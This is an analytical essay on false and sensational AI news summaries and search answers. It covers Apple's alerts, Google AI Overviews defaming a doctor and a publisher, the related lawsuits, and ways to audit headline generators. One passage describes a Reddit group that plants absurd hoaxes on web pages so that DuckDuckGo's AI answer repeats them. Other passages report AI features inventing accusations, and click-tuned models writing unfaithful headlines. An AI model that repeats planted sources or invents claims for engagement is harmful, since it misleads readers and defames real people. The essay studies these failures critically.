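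When three stories share one alert, each gets only a few words. Shortening "arrest warrant" to "arrested" changes an order for an arrest into a report that one happened. The Mangione error may have a similar cause, since the news about him concerned a shooting and a very short summary has little room to make clear who shot whom. The model's small size probably made such errors more likely. Willison (2024), in *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*, understood that the summaries came from an Apple model with about 3 billion parameters, running on the phone. That is less than half the size of Qwen3-8B, the small model in the Stanford simulation.

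Some of Apple's summaries confused one person with another. ChannelNews' *Apple’s Controversial AI-Powered News Summaries Suspended* describes a BBC Sport alert about a tennis player coming out as gay. Apple's summary named Rafael Nadal instead of the player in the story. Nadal's name would probably attract more attention, but the false claim isn't negative.

Clicks are a poor explanation for these false summaries. Apple promoted the summaries as a way to reduce interruptions, and a good summary often saves the user from opening the app. When Apple responded to the BBC, it mentioned user feedback as a measure. iDownloadBlog's *Apple has temporarily disabled notification summaries for news and entertainment* quotes its statement that the features were in beta and improving "with the help of user feedback". iPhone owners could report a bad summary, but Apple didn't say how many had.

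The BBC complained in December, and in January Apple promised an update that would make it clearer when AI had written a summary. Critics said a label wasn't enough. Later that month Apple switched off the summaries for news and entertainment apps in a test version of its next software update, as BBC News' *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reports. By then people had also found errors in summaries of Sky News and Washington Post alerts. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders said the feature shouldn't return until there was "zero risk" of inaccurate headlines, which no one can guarantee with a language model.

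### "What happened to Dr. Ed Hope?"

Ed Hope is a British doctor with nearly 500,000 YouTube followers. Google's AI Overview, the AI answer above its search results, stated that the medical council had suspended him in June 2025 for selling sick notes, which excuse people from work. It gave profit as his motive and mentioned critics. Search Engine Land's *Doctor* reports that Hope had faced no complaint, investigation or sanction in ten years of practice.

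Hope thinks the AI combined three unrelated facts. His channel is called "Dr. Hope's Sick Notes", he hadn't posted a video for months, and a different doctor had been involved in a real sick-note scandal. This is his reconstruction, but it accounts for nearly everything in the false story.

The search that produced it was "what happened to dr. ed hope sick notes", which suggests that something had happened to him, when nothing much had. AI tools commonly fail to challenge a question's false premise, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). When Search Engine Land repeated the search later, the new answer no longer mentioned the suspension. Instead, it said that Hope was an online creator, possibly a video game streamer, who had been through some "drama" over a brand deal. So the wording of the search probably explains part of the original error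 too.

AI Overviews also tend to reduce clicks on the websites they summarise. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* cites research on 300,000 search terms in which clicks to the top-ranking pages fell by 34.5% when an overview appeared. Google could still be tuning the overviews for another kind of engagement, such as repeat searches. Google has been vague about their accuracy. Security Management quotes a spokesperson saying that the company works to make the "overwhelming majority" of responses accurate, a phrase that could describe an error rate of 10% or 0.1%.

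### The president and the rabies

In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's Search Assist, which puts a short AI answer above the search results, displayed false claims that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June and that Vice President JD Vance had died of it too. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026), the answer cited a false article from a site called WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report about a man in Ohio.

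The story came from r/poisonai, a Reddit group with about 45,000 members who post absurd claims in the hope that AI systems will repeat them. WKNA49 had published the group's story as if it were news. The search in the published screenshot was "when did trump die of rabies", so this answer was also a response to a leading query.

DuckDuckGo said that Search Assist had been "deliberately tricked". The company fixed the answer and planned updates. According to its help pages, Search Assist scans the web, writes a brief answer and links to one or two sources. With so few sources, one planted page can supply most of the answer. The help pages don't cover how the company judges the quality of the answers.

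One of the cited sources did support the claim about Trump, so the claim wasn't strictly a confabulation, and a check for faithfulness to that source would have passed it. To catch the error, DuckDuckGo would have had to judge whether the site was reliable, or notice that no major news organisation had reported the death of a president.

People also favoured the dramatic claim in this case. The group's members had claimed that blue whales are orange and that watering a brick will grow a house, but the rabies story became their favourite. Reddit users may have singled out the most sensational falsehood by giving it attention before any AI system summarised it. If so, engagement can influence an AI feature's output even when the company that runs it ignores clicks.

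### Which errors become news

Like the false headlines in Discover, these cases became known because they were striking. Pixel Envy's *BBC Complains to Apple Over Misleading Shooting Headline* mentions in passing a much duller error that a blogger found in his own alerts. Apple's AI had described an anti-vaccine lawyer as a "vaccine lawyer". That reverses the point of the story, which was that an opponent of vaccines was helping to choose health officials, but it sounds so ordinary that most people would miss the error.

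Journalists choosing which errors to publish can create the same pattern as a company choosing texts by clicks. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a feature makes 1,000 errors, of which 100 are dramatic, and that journalists report one in 20 of the dramatic errors and one in 1,000 of the dull ones. They will report five dramatic errors and about one dull one. By the selection formula given earlier, with f = 0.1 and w = 50, about 85% of the published errors are dramatic, compared with 10% of all errors.

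Collections of AI incidents have the same bias. The AI Incident Database generally accepts only incidents that someone outside the database has already reported, though it makes an exception for unreported variants of a known incident. Its three reports on the rabies story came from two technology sites and a fact-checker.

Lawsuits are even more selective, because defamation law covers only statements that damage someone's reputation. If an AI summary gets a man's birthplace wrong, he has no defamation claim.

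The other distortion comes from the news itself. The two Apple alerts about Mangione and Netanyahu contained six items. Four concerned the police or the courts, one was about a Syrian mother who wanted Bashar al-Assad punished, and one was about a politician withdrawing from consideration for a post. An error in almost any of them would have looked serious. Randomly swapping two names in the BBC's alert could have produced the sensational claim "South Korea police raid Assad's office".

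People choose the subject of a search summary by what they search for, and they often search for a name because they suspect a scandal. A fair test therefore has to compare how dramatic each false summary is with an accurate summary of the same story, not with text in general. Random errors should sometimes make a story milder, as the "vaccine lawyer" error did.

### The Munich ruling

In a German case of mistaken identity in January 2026, people who searched for a Munich publisher's name together with the German word for "scam" got an AI Overview that began with "Yes" and said the company was known for dubious business practices. Google's autocomplete had suggested adding the word, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026). The suggestion may have supplied the premise that the AI summary confirmed.

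On 28 May 2026, the Munich Regional Court granted most of the injunction that the publisher and a subsidiary had requested. The AI had confused the two companies with others that ran subscription traps. None of the linked pages connected the two companies to those others, and the first source cited didn't mention either one.

German courts had long treated search engines as intermediaries, responsible for other people's pages only after someone notified them of an obvious violation. In 2013 the Federal Court of Justice also limited a search engine's duties over autocomplete suggestions to cases where it had received a complaint. The Munich court refused to extend this protection to AI Overviews. PPC Land's account of the judgment gives three reasons:

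- An overview has its own wording and structure, so it is Google's own statement.
- It contained claims that appeared in none of the sources.
- The victims couldn't sue the source websites, which had never made those claims, so protecting Google would leave them with no remedy.

Google argued that users know they should check AI answers. The court replied that an overview reads as a complete answer and gives people no reason to check it. It added that Google could compare an overview with its sources without contacting anyone. The court in effect treated this comparison, a faithfulness check, as something a company can reasonably be expected to do.

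Google can now be fined up to €250,000 each time it repeats one of the banned claims. It had argued that a change to the system had already removed the texts, but the court wasn't satisfied that they wouldn't come back. The publishers lost on two smaller points, including one over the claim that they worked with a debt collection agency. The court didn't consider that claim damaging enough to make Google prove it was true.

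The injunction is preliminary. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported on 15 June that Google was set to appeal.

### Robby Starbuck's suit against Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative American activist, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025. His complaint lists 22 false statements that he says Google's AI made about him between 14 August and 17 October that year. They include invented accusations of sexual assault, an invented criminal record and four claims that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol. Google doesn't contend that any of the statements is true. Mediaite's *Lawsuit Accuses Google’s AI of Fabricating News Articles That Never Existed* reports that Starbuck says the AI supported its claims with links to nonexistent articles and connected him to a murder that took place when he was two.

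Google and Starbuck disagree about the cause of the false claims, but neither has blamed clicks. Google blames hallucinations. *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit* (Brittain, 2025) reports Google's argument that Starbuck deliberately misused its tools to produce them. If that's right, this is another case of leading queries. Starbuck says Google engineered its AI to damage people whose politics its executives dislike. His evidence is that the AI generated this explanation in response to a question. A chatbot that makes up newspaper articles could easily make up this explanation too, so its answer is weak evidence about how Google built it.

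On 24 July 2026, Judge Adams refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). At this stage a Delaware court asks only whether the plaintiff could possibly succeed, so she had to accept even the AI's confession for now, "sensational as that theory may be". She did not decide whether the statements were legally defamatory, and Google had assumed for the sake of argument that an AI's output can be defamatory. The case can now go to discovery, where each side must hand over evidence.

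Because Starbuck is a public figure, he will have to prove "actual malice", meaning that the people responsible at Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. His best evidence may be his warnings. He complained publicly in 2023 and 2024, and Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025. The second letter arrived two days before the first statement in his list. The judge hasn't seen the letters, so it isn't known which claims they identified.

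Other courts have reached different stages:

| Case | Court | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI | Georgia | OpenAI won in May 2025, after discovery |
| A surgeon's suit against Google | Frankfurt | The court accepted in September 2025 that Google could be liable, but found that the summary wasn't false |
| A suit over a chatbot's fabrication | Hamburg | The court applied the law protecting reputation in September 2025 |
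| An unfair competition suit | Hamm | The court found a similar duty in May 2026 and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice |
| Wolf River Electric v. Google | Minnesota | A federal judge ruled in January 2026 that Google had tried too late to move the case out of state court |

Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees the German decisions as converging on the view that a company is responsible for what its AI writes. The Federal Court of Justice could still disagree when it hears the Hamm appeal.

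### What an error costs

Google's AI falsely said that Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor, faced a lawsuit from Minnesota's attorney general. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that customers cancelled their contracts after searching for the company on Google. Wolf River put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). Without a successful lawsuit, the contractor bears those losses, and Google has little financial reason to prevent similar errors.

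Suppose a company can launch a bolder version of its AI summaries that earns an extra €500 for every million summaries but writes ten more defamatory ones. If each successful claim costs €100,000 and one in 100 defamatory summaries leads to one, the expected cost is

10 × 0.01 × €100,000 = €10,000

This expected cost is twenty times the gain. If only one in 10,000 leads to a claim, the expected cost falls to €100 and the bolder version is profitable. The cost equals the gain at one in 2,000. These figures are invented, but they show why the effect of liability depends so much on whether victims find out. Hope didn't know how long the false answer about him had been online or how many people had read it.

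Liability also deters false accusations more than it deters false teasers like "Steam Machine price revealed", which defame nobody. A company that responded only to the threat of lawsuits might end up with fewer invented accusations but just as many invented teasers.

Under the American standard for public figures, a company faces more legal risk once it knows a statement is false, which gives it a reason to act on complaints but perhaps also a reason not to look for errors. The Munich court put more weight on what Google could have checked. It did not decide whether Google has to check before anyone complains, because the publishers had complained and a similar summary still appeared eight days later.

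### Separating clicks from ordinary error

Dramatic falsehoods appear in AI summaries even where no click tuning is known, so finding a few in a click-tuned feature doesn't show that the tuning caused them. Showing that would require evidence that the feature produces more of them than it would without the tuning, given the same stories and summary length.

Suppose an untuned feature writes 20 false summaries per 1,000, and eight of them are more dramatic than their sources. After click tuning, it writes 30 false summaries per 1,000. If 12 of the 30 are more dramatic than their sources, the feature has become less accurate, but the dramatic share of its errors is still 40%. If 20 are, that share has risen to about 67%, as the hypothesis predicts.

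Even a shift like that could have another cause, such as a new model or a change in the instructions made at the same time. The evidence that click incentives were responsible would be much stronger if the dramatic falsehoods had drawn more clicks than accurate summaries of the same stories, and if giving clicks more weight produced more such falsehoods.

Nobody has published a comparison like this for Google's Discover headlines. Google's "Steam Machine price revealed" and Apple's "Netanyahu arrested" contain much the same mistake, since both report events that hadn't happened. Google has said it wants people to click through from Discover, while Apple wanted to interrupt people less, but readers couldn't infer that difference from the wording of the two errors.

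## Objectives that weigh accuracy as well as clicks

A company can change its feature's objective, the quantity the system is designed to maximise, without first proving that clicks caused its false headlines. It can lower a headline's score if the headline is likely to be false, or use clicks only to choose among headlines that have passed an accuracy check.

### Penalties and gates

Suppose an AI headline writer produces three candidates, each with a predicted CTR and an estimated chance of being false. All the numbers are invented. A penalty gives each candidate the score

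score = CTR in percentage points − λ × chance of falsehood

where the chance runs from 0 to 1 and λ sets how much a falsehood costs.

| Headline | CTR | Chance of falsehood | Score if λ = 1 | Score if λ = 10 | Score if λ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0% | 1% | 1.99 | 1.90 | 1.50 |
| B | 2.4% | 2% | 2.38 | 2.20 | 1.40 |
| C | 3.0% | 40% | 2.60 | −1.00 | −17.00 |

B overtakes C once λ exceeds about 1.6, and A overtakes B only once λ exceeds 40. If the company shows each headline 1,000 times, a λ of 1.6 means that it would accept one more false headline in return for 16 more clicks. At a λ of 40, it would require 400 more clicks. A company that selects on clicks alone has in effect set λ to zero.

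A gate rejects every candidate whose chance of being false is above some limit, then picks the most clickable of the rest, so nobody has to decide how many clicks would make up for a false headline. With a limit of 5%, the gate removes C and picks B.

The two methods differ most when a doubtful headline has a very high CTR. With λ at 10, a headline with a 40% chance of being false would still beat B if its CTR were above 6.2%, while the gate would reject it at any CTR. The right λ also depends on the product. If all three CTRs were ten times higher, as they might be for suggested searches, C would beat B again at λ = 10, by 26 to 23.8.

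The gate's weakness is that it treats a 4.9% chance of falsehood the same as a 0.1% chance. If riskier headlines tend to get more clicks, the selected headlines will cluster just under the limit. A company could combine the two methods, using a gate to reject the worst candidates and a penalty for the rest. The company also needs a fallback, such as the publisher's own headline, for when the gate rejects every candidate.

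A weighted sum can work like a gate if the penalty is big enough. In the Alibaba reward described earlier, passing the quality rules earned 0.6, and predicted CTR could add at most 0.4, so a suggestion that failed the rules could never outscore one that passed, even if every user was certain to click it.

Both methods depend on the estimated chance of falsehood. If the system estimates a 4% chance that C is false when the real chance is 40%, C passes the gate and wins. It also wins under the penalty with λ at 10.

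### What an imperfect checker lets through

Suppose a generator writes sixteen candidates per story, 2% of its candidates are false, and a checker misses a fifth of the false ones. Each candidate then has a 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.4% chance of being false and passing. The chance that at least one of the sixteen does so is

1 − 0.996¹⁶ = 6.2%

If false headlines always win on clicks, users will see a false headline in 6.2% of cases. The rate would be 27.6% without the checker, but only about 2% if users were shown the generator's first attempt unchecked. To match that 2%, the checker would have to catch about 94% of false candidates. Cutting the number of candidates to four would do more, lowering the rate to 1.6%.

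If clicks were unrelated to falsehood, only about 0.4% of the headlines shown would be false. The checker's value therefore depends heavily on whether the falsehoods it misses are the ones people click.

Researchers have found similar limits in maths and programming. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) point out in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that generating more attempts can't lower the chance that a checker accepts a wrong one. In their coding tests, the best number of attempts was often below ten when wrong answers were penalised.

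Checkers tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of adding more. If three checkers each missed a fifth of false headlines independently, and a headline had to pass all three, only 0.8% of the false ones would get through. But Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reports that a third of the wrong answers to a set of maths problems fooled at least six of eight language models acting as judges. When most judges share a mistake, a majority vote can even make the accepted answers less reliable, as happened with the maths problems but not with a set of science questions.

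Iyengar also found that in three coding tests, checkers wrongly accepted more programs from stronger generators. A company that upgrades its headline-writing model should therefore retest its checker. Headlines may be easier to check than maths because they can be compared with the article, but several models could accept the same plausible misreading of it.

### Steering a headline word by word

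A method published in March 2026 applies a penalty while the model is still writing. Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait*, use two small models to guide a larger one. Before the larger model adds a word, the guides score the unfinished headline with each possible next word:

adjusted score = log p(word) + λ_pos × engagement score − λ_neg × clickbait score

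Here p(word) is the probability that the larger model gives the word, and the two λs set the strength of each guide.

Aperstein and colleagues think clickbait is an exaggerated form of legitimate techniques. They list ten pairs, such as a question that raises a real uncertainty and one that implies a false premise. To train the guides, they took neutral Reuters headlines and had GPT-4o-mini write a clickbait version of each. They then cut all the headlines into fragments so that the guides could learn to score incomplete text. They trained the engagement guide to recognise techniques they expected to attract readers, without using any click data.

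The clickbait guide scored the clickbait version higher than a neutral headline in more than 99% of comparisons on new headlines made the same way. However, every neutral headline came from Reuters and every clickbait one from GPT-4o-mini, so the guide may partly have learned to distinguish Reuters text from GPT-4o-mini text.

The evidence for the rewriting itself consists of five examples with mixed results. One original reported that Lockheed Martin had won a $450 million Pentagon contract. With the clickbait penalty on, the rewrite called the deal "lucrative" and asked "But at What Cost to Taxpayers?", but omitted the $450 million figure, which answers that question. The rewrite without the penalty kept the figure. Another rewrite with the penalty on described a gambling boom in Venezuela as "Troubled Citizens' Frenzied Quest for Luck".

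The penalty may have been too weak. The clickbait score runs from 0 to 1 and λ_neg was 1, so at each step the penalty could cut a word's odds relative to another word by a factor of 2.7 at most. A word strongly favored by the larger model or the engagement guide could still be chosen.

Aperstein and colleagues didn't test the rewrites on readers, count clicks or measure faithfulness, and the formula has no term for accuracy. "Steam Machine price revealed" is plainly worded, so it would probably get a low clickbait score.

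### Training on clicks and faithfulness together

Baidu has trained a headline writer on both. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Generate to Explore, Select to Exploit*, describe a model that writes several headlines for each item in a news and video feed. A second system then picks one for each user. The writer's reward combines predicted CTR, faithfulness, length, variety and difference from the original headline. The researchers then removed the faithfulness part and trained the model again:

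| Training | Predicted click score | Entailment score |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of headlines with high CTRs | 9.16 | 75.66 |
| All rewards | 11.38 | 80.17 |
| All rewards except faithfulness | 12.79 | 47.32 |

The entailment score, an automatic measure of whether the content supports the headline, fell by about 40% when the model had no reward for faithfulness. Chen and colleagues describe the resulting headlines as clickbait or hallucinations. This is some of the most direct evidence that training a generator on predicted clicks can produce unsupported headlines, but it doesn't show that the headlines were dramatic or negative. An off-topic headline would also score badly, and some may have been off-topic, because the model's headlines also shared far fewer words with the originals.

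Faithfulness is one term in a weighted sum in Chen and colleagues' reward, although they call it a "hard constraint". If that term's weight were too low, a very clickable falsehood could still earn a higher reward than an accurate alternative.

In a live test on a platform with over 100 million daily users, the full system raised CTR by 2.57% and dwell time, the time users spend on the content, by 0.87%. Chen and colleagues take the rise in dwell time as proof that the headlines weren't clickbait. But if dwell time means total time per user, it rose less than clicks did, so people spent about 2% less time per click. The version without the faithfulness reward never went live, so its higher click score is only a prediction.

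In a second experiment, described in *Balancing Engagement and Polarization*, Cheng, Ofek and Yoganarasimhan (2025) trained one model to rewrite New York Times articles to be more engaging, and another to do so without making them more politically polarising. Google's Gemini model rated the rewrites. The first model raised engagement by 2.57 points and polarisation by 1.75. The second raised engagement by 2.13 points, about a sixth less than the first, and polarisation by 0.80, less than half as much.

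It did this partly by toning down provocative language, which was closely linked to polarisation but only weakly to engagement. If falsehood has little effect on clicks, as the Upworthy results suggest, a company might be able to remove most of it with just as little loss of engagement.

Accuracy wasn't part of either model's objective. Cheng and colleagues checked 983 rewritten articles by hand, found signs of hallucination in 3%, and concluded that it wasn't a significant problem. That is about 30 articles, and a newspaper that published them would probably consider the problem significant. In one published example, the model trained only for engagement reworded the Times's paraphrase of the historian Robert Dallek and put it in quotation marks, while the other model kept one of his real quotations.

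Sudhir suggests changing what a model learns from clicks. A language model proposes reasons why one headline beat another, and the researchers train on the reasons that hold up across other tests. He reports that this method produced better engagement than ordinary training, using only a quarter of the tests, and avoided the narrow, repetitive vocabulary. But a reason that correctly explains clicks, such as surprise, can apply equally well to a false headline.

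### Surveys, return visits and long experiments

A company could also replace clicks with a better measure of what readers want. Chartbeat's *What AI Headline Testing reveals about audience engagement* describes "engaged clicks", which count only visitors who then read the page for a sustained period. Like the reading-time measures Facebook adopted for its feed, this should catch misleading teasers but not a false detail in the headline of a gripping article.

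Time measures are also hard to turn into a reward model. Jung and An found that models could learn to predict clicks and likes from text, but none predicted watch time from text alone much better than chance. A generator trained on those watch-time predictions would learn mostly from noise.

Anything the company measures after the click covers only people who clicked. At a click-through rate of 2%, 98 of every 100 people who see a headline don't open the article, so they are the least likely to learn that the headline was wrong.

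Surveys can reach those people, but asking whether they are satisfied may not expose a false headline, since someone who believes it may be satisfied with it. Asking what they now believe and comparing their answers with the article would be more useful. Serra-Garcia rewarded one group of her freelance writers based on readers' answers to such questions. Among people who saw only the summaries, those who read summaries written for clicks or shares scored six to seven percentage points lower than those who read that group's summaries. Such a quiz can reveal missing information as well as false statements, though it misses any falsehood that the questions don't cover.

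Return visits could reflect a gradual loss of trust, but one headline has little effect on whether someone comes back. Suppose 60% of users return within a month, and false headlines lower that to 59.9%. By the standard formula, a company would need about 3.8 million users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Most publishers have too few users to run that experiment, though Google could.

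A long-run experiment would keep two random groups of users on different versions of the feature for months, giving people time to notice that the headlines are unreliable and stop trusting them. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024) suggest in *Clickbait vs. Quality* that a platform optimising for engagement may lose users over such a period if they have an alternative.

Still, a user who never discovers a falsehood won't leave because of it. The experiment also misses harm to people who aren't users, such as a doctor whom the feature falsely accuses of misconduct. And if a scandal over false headlines puts people off the product, it will probably put off both groups, so comparing the groups won't reveal the damage.

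### A model of clickbait and quality

Immorlica and colleagues' main subject is what happens when content creators adapt to a platform's ranking. In their model, each creator chooses an amount of quality, q, and an amount of "gaming tricks" such as clickbait, g. In the simplest version:

engagement = q + g

cost to the creator = q + γg

benefit to the user = q − g/t + α

Tricks are easier to produce than quality, so γ is at least 0 and below 1. The number t is the user's tolerance for tricks, and α is the benefit of content made with no effort on tricks or quality. The platform shows each user the most engaging item among those whose benefit to that user is at least zero. Creators earn a fixed amount when the platform shows their item, and Immorlica and colleagues look for an equilibrium in which no creator could do better by changing strategy.

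Suppose α and t are both 1 and tricks are free. A creator with a quality of 0.5 can add 1.5 units of tricks before users leave. This raises the item's engagement from 0.5 to 2 and cuts the user's benefit from 1.5 to zero. Competing creators do the same, so users get no benefit. If the platform picked items at random, creators would have no reason to invest in tricks or quality, and users would get the basic benefit of 1.

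Immorlica and colleagues prove that when users are all alike and α is positive, ranking by engagement leaves them worse off than random recommendations. When users differ in their tolerance for tricks, either method can leave them better off.

Ranking by quality can produce more engagement than ranking by engagement when there are enough different types of users. Under engagement ranking, each creator aims at one type of user and can win only a small share of the audience, so they invest little in quality. When all users are identical, ranking by engagement produces at least as much engagement as ranking by quality.

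Immorlica and colleagues find that making tricks harder can lower the average quality of what people read, because creators spend more of their effort on the tricks. They therefore suggest that platforms publish their ranking formulas, so that creators don't have to spend effort working out how to game them.

In the model, tricks and quality also tend to rise together, since an item with more tricks needs more quality to keep its readers. The researchers looked for this pattern in tweets that Milli and colleagues collected, and found that angrier tweets got slightly more likes (a correlation of 0.13 in the ranked feed). But likes are a poor measure of quality, and an angry tweet may get them because it is angry.

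The model assumes that users can tell how much an item will benefit them before they read it. Their willingness to walk away limits the tricks. A false headline works because readers can't tell that it's false, so nothing in the model would limit it. The model also fits publishers competing for a place in Discover better than it fits Google's own AI headlines, since Google controls the generator and could change its objective.

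Ranking by quality is an ideal in the model, because platforms usually can't observe quality directly. With AI headlines, they can observe part of it by comparing each headline with its article.

### Does accuracy cost clicks?

The commercial objection is that accuracy reduces clicks. In one sense this is true, because removing candidates can never raise the highest predicted CTR. In the example with three headlines, the gate removes C (3.0%) and leaves B (2.4%) as the best option, which loses a fifth of the predicted clicks.

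Most published estimates are smaller, and most are not based on real clicks. Adding the faithfulness reward at Baidu lowered the predicted click score by 11%, but real clicks might have fallen less.

Serra-Garcia's experiment gives the best support for the objection, because real readers clicked less on the summaries written to inform. However, the writers who were paid for clicks drew more of them without making more false statements, so a filter that removed only false statements might have lost few of those extra clicks.

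Other results suggest that accurate text can attract more engagement than what a company shows now. Baidu's live system, which included faithfulness in its reward, drew more engagement than the original headlines. Bago, Muller and Bonnefon, in *Using generative AI to increase sceptics' engagement with climate science*, had a language model reword headlines to provoke less disagreement and negative emotion without changing the facts. The new headlines got more bookmarks and upvotes, especially from the most sceptical readers. Those readers had been avoiding the subject, so softer wording may not work as well on people who already read the news.

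A company that adds an accuracy requirement will probably get fewer clicks than it would with the most clickable text, but not necessarily fewer than it gets today. Some of the clicks it loses may have been useful to readers. In Serra-Garcia's experiment, the people who clicked read the research materials and learned more. This made up for most of what the summaries written for clicks had left out, so readers of those summaries knew about as much overall as readers of the more informative ones, although the majority who didn't click knew less.

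## How to audit a feature for sensational falsehoods

Baidu trained its headline generator with and without a reward for faithfulness, which nearly tested whether clicks make an AI feature invent sensational claims. But its automatic score couldn't distinguish a shocking invention from an off-topic line. A company could answer this question for its own product with an experiment that requires little more than raters' time.

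### Two versions with one difference

A company whose news app has an AI headline writer tuned for clicks could draw a random sample of articles, give each one to the tuned version and an untuned one, and compare the headlines. Both versions need the same underlying model, instructions and length limit. Otherwise, differences between the headlines might come from a model upgrade or a tighter word limit.

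How to build the untuned version depends on how the company uses clicks in the tuned one. If it picks among candidates by predicted clicks, the untuned version picks one at random. If it trained the generator on clicks, the untuned version gets the same amount of training on the same headlines, but with the click results shuffled so that the "winners" are random. Using the model from before this training would be slightly less fair, because any further training can make a model more prone to errors.

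If the company used A/B tests only to decide which instructions to keep, there is no single untuned version. It could rerun the instructions from its past tests and check whether the winning instructions produced more false headlines than the losing ones.

Raters can judge headlines that never go live, so the experiment needn't show anyone a false one.

### Four separate scores

The raters see the headlines in random order and don't know which version produced them. They score falsehood, negativity, drama and harm separately, because a headline often scores high on some and low on others. Google's "US reverses foreign drone ban" was false and dramatic but cheerful. The invented suspension of Dr Hope would score high on all four, while changing 78 deaths to 80 would hardly affect any score except falsehood. For negativity and drama, the raters compare each headline with an accurate summary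 of the same story, since some news is grim in any wording.

Raters may still guess which version a headline came from if the tuned headlines are more breathless, and they may then look harder for mistakes in the tuned ones. One group could therefore check the claims after someone has rewritten them in plain words, while another group scores the tone without knowing which headlines are true. Rewriting can remove a false impression that depends on the wording, so a few ordinary readers should also say what they believe after reading the original headlines.

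Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, offer a scheme for longer texts. A language model splits each overview into single facts, then gives each fact one of five labels:

- clear: a cited page states it directly
- vague: the cited pages support it only in broader terms
- ambiguous: the cited pages conflict
- incorrect: a cited page contradicts it
- omitted: no cited page mentions it

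One overview described the Artemis II spacecraft as orbiting the Moon, but the cited pages described a loop around it, so the claim was incorrect. An audit for inventions should also count claims that the source doesn't mention ("omitted" claims), because an invented detail often doesn't contradict the source.

### Rating harm

Many falsehoods do little damage. *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, by the fact-checking charity Full Fact with the University of Westminster, rates 112 pieces of AI-made or AI-altered misinformation for accuracy and potential harm. It classes 94 as substantively false or misleading and 18 as only narrowly inaccurate. Only 46 of the 112 had substantive potential for specific consequences, such as violence, financial loss or damage to health, so at least 48 of the 94 had little or no such potential. The items aren't a random sample, so the proportions don't apply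 to AI text in general, but the same two ratings would work for headlines.

*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) suggests that raters do better with specific questions than with general ones. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to grade Google's AI Overviews on health questions against checklists written by doctors. When a checklist asked whether the overview was free of factual errors, 93.4% passed. Other checklists named a particular inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, such as advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. Of the overviews graded on these specific checklists, 22.2% made at least one such claim. Among overviews that had passed the general check, the figure was 28%.

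Before seeing the AI's headlines, an editor could write down the most harmful plausible misreading of each article. For a story about an arrest warrant, that misreading would be that the person is under arrest.

### Rating a question's premise

For a suggested prompt, the rater uses the negation test described earlier to write down what must be true for the question to make sense, then looks for it in the material the prompt refers to. In this invented example, the source article reports only that a mayor has missed three council meetings.

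| Suggested prompt | Premise | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Why has the mayor missed three meetings? | The mayor missed three meetings | Supported |
| Why did the mayor resign? | The mayor resigned | Unsupported |
| Did the mayor resign? | None | No false premise, but a hint |
| mayor resignation scandal | None stated | Depends on what readers infer |

To rate the last two, the company could show them to ordinary readers and ask what they think has happened. If these readers are far more likely than readers shown a neutral prompt to believe someone has resigned, the suggestion is misleading even though it contains no explicit claim.

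Auditors should also tap each prompt that has an unsupported premise and record whether the answer corrects it. NPR and NewsGuard ran a similar test with 30 questions based on foreign propaganda. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* that every chatbot caught the false premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a Kyiv monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Huo (2026) adds in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* that AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots, so the company has to test the product that will actually answer the prompts.

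An answer can also mention a false premise without rejecting it. *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* (Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam) found that overviews generally debunked the conspiracy theories studied. But 12.5% of the overviews about "15-minute cities", an urban planning idea, presented false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. Raters should count such answers as failing to correct the premise.

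Users who don't tap a question never see the correction, so the audit's main figure should be false premises per 1,000 showings.

### How many headlines it takes

By the usual standards, an experiment should have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (its power) and a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist (its significance level). If the two versions' true rates of false headlines are p₁ and p₂, the number of headlines needed from each version is about

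n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. Telling 2% from 3% takes about 3,800 headlines per version. Telling 1.66% from 4.79%, the rates for Qwen in the Stanford simulation, takes about 500.

Using the same articles for both versions can reduce the number of articles needed, because a confusing article may cause errors in both. If half of the untuned version's false headlines are on articles that the tuned version also gets wrong, about 2,350 articles are enough to tell 2% from 3%. The unit of analysis should be the headline rather than the claim, because five false claims in one summary may all come from a single misreading and so not be independent evidence.

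Checking whether errors have become more dramatic can take far more headlines than checking whether they have become more common. If the dramatic share of false headlines rose from 40% to 67%, as in the earlier example, the company would need about 50 false headlines from each version to detect the change. At a 2% error rate, it would have to check 2,500 headlines from the untuned version to find that many. Detecting a rise from 40% to 50% would require about 19,000. A company could therefore easily learn that its feature had become less accurate without learning whether the errors had become more dramatic.

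If two raters each spend two minutes on a headline, 7,600 headlines take about 500 hours. Google could easily afford that, but a small publisher might want an automated judge to do most of the rating.

### When the judges are wrong

Simple agreement between raters means little when false headlines are rare. Two raters who each called a random 2% of headlines false would agree 96% of the time. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

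κ = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

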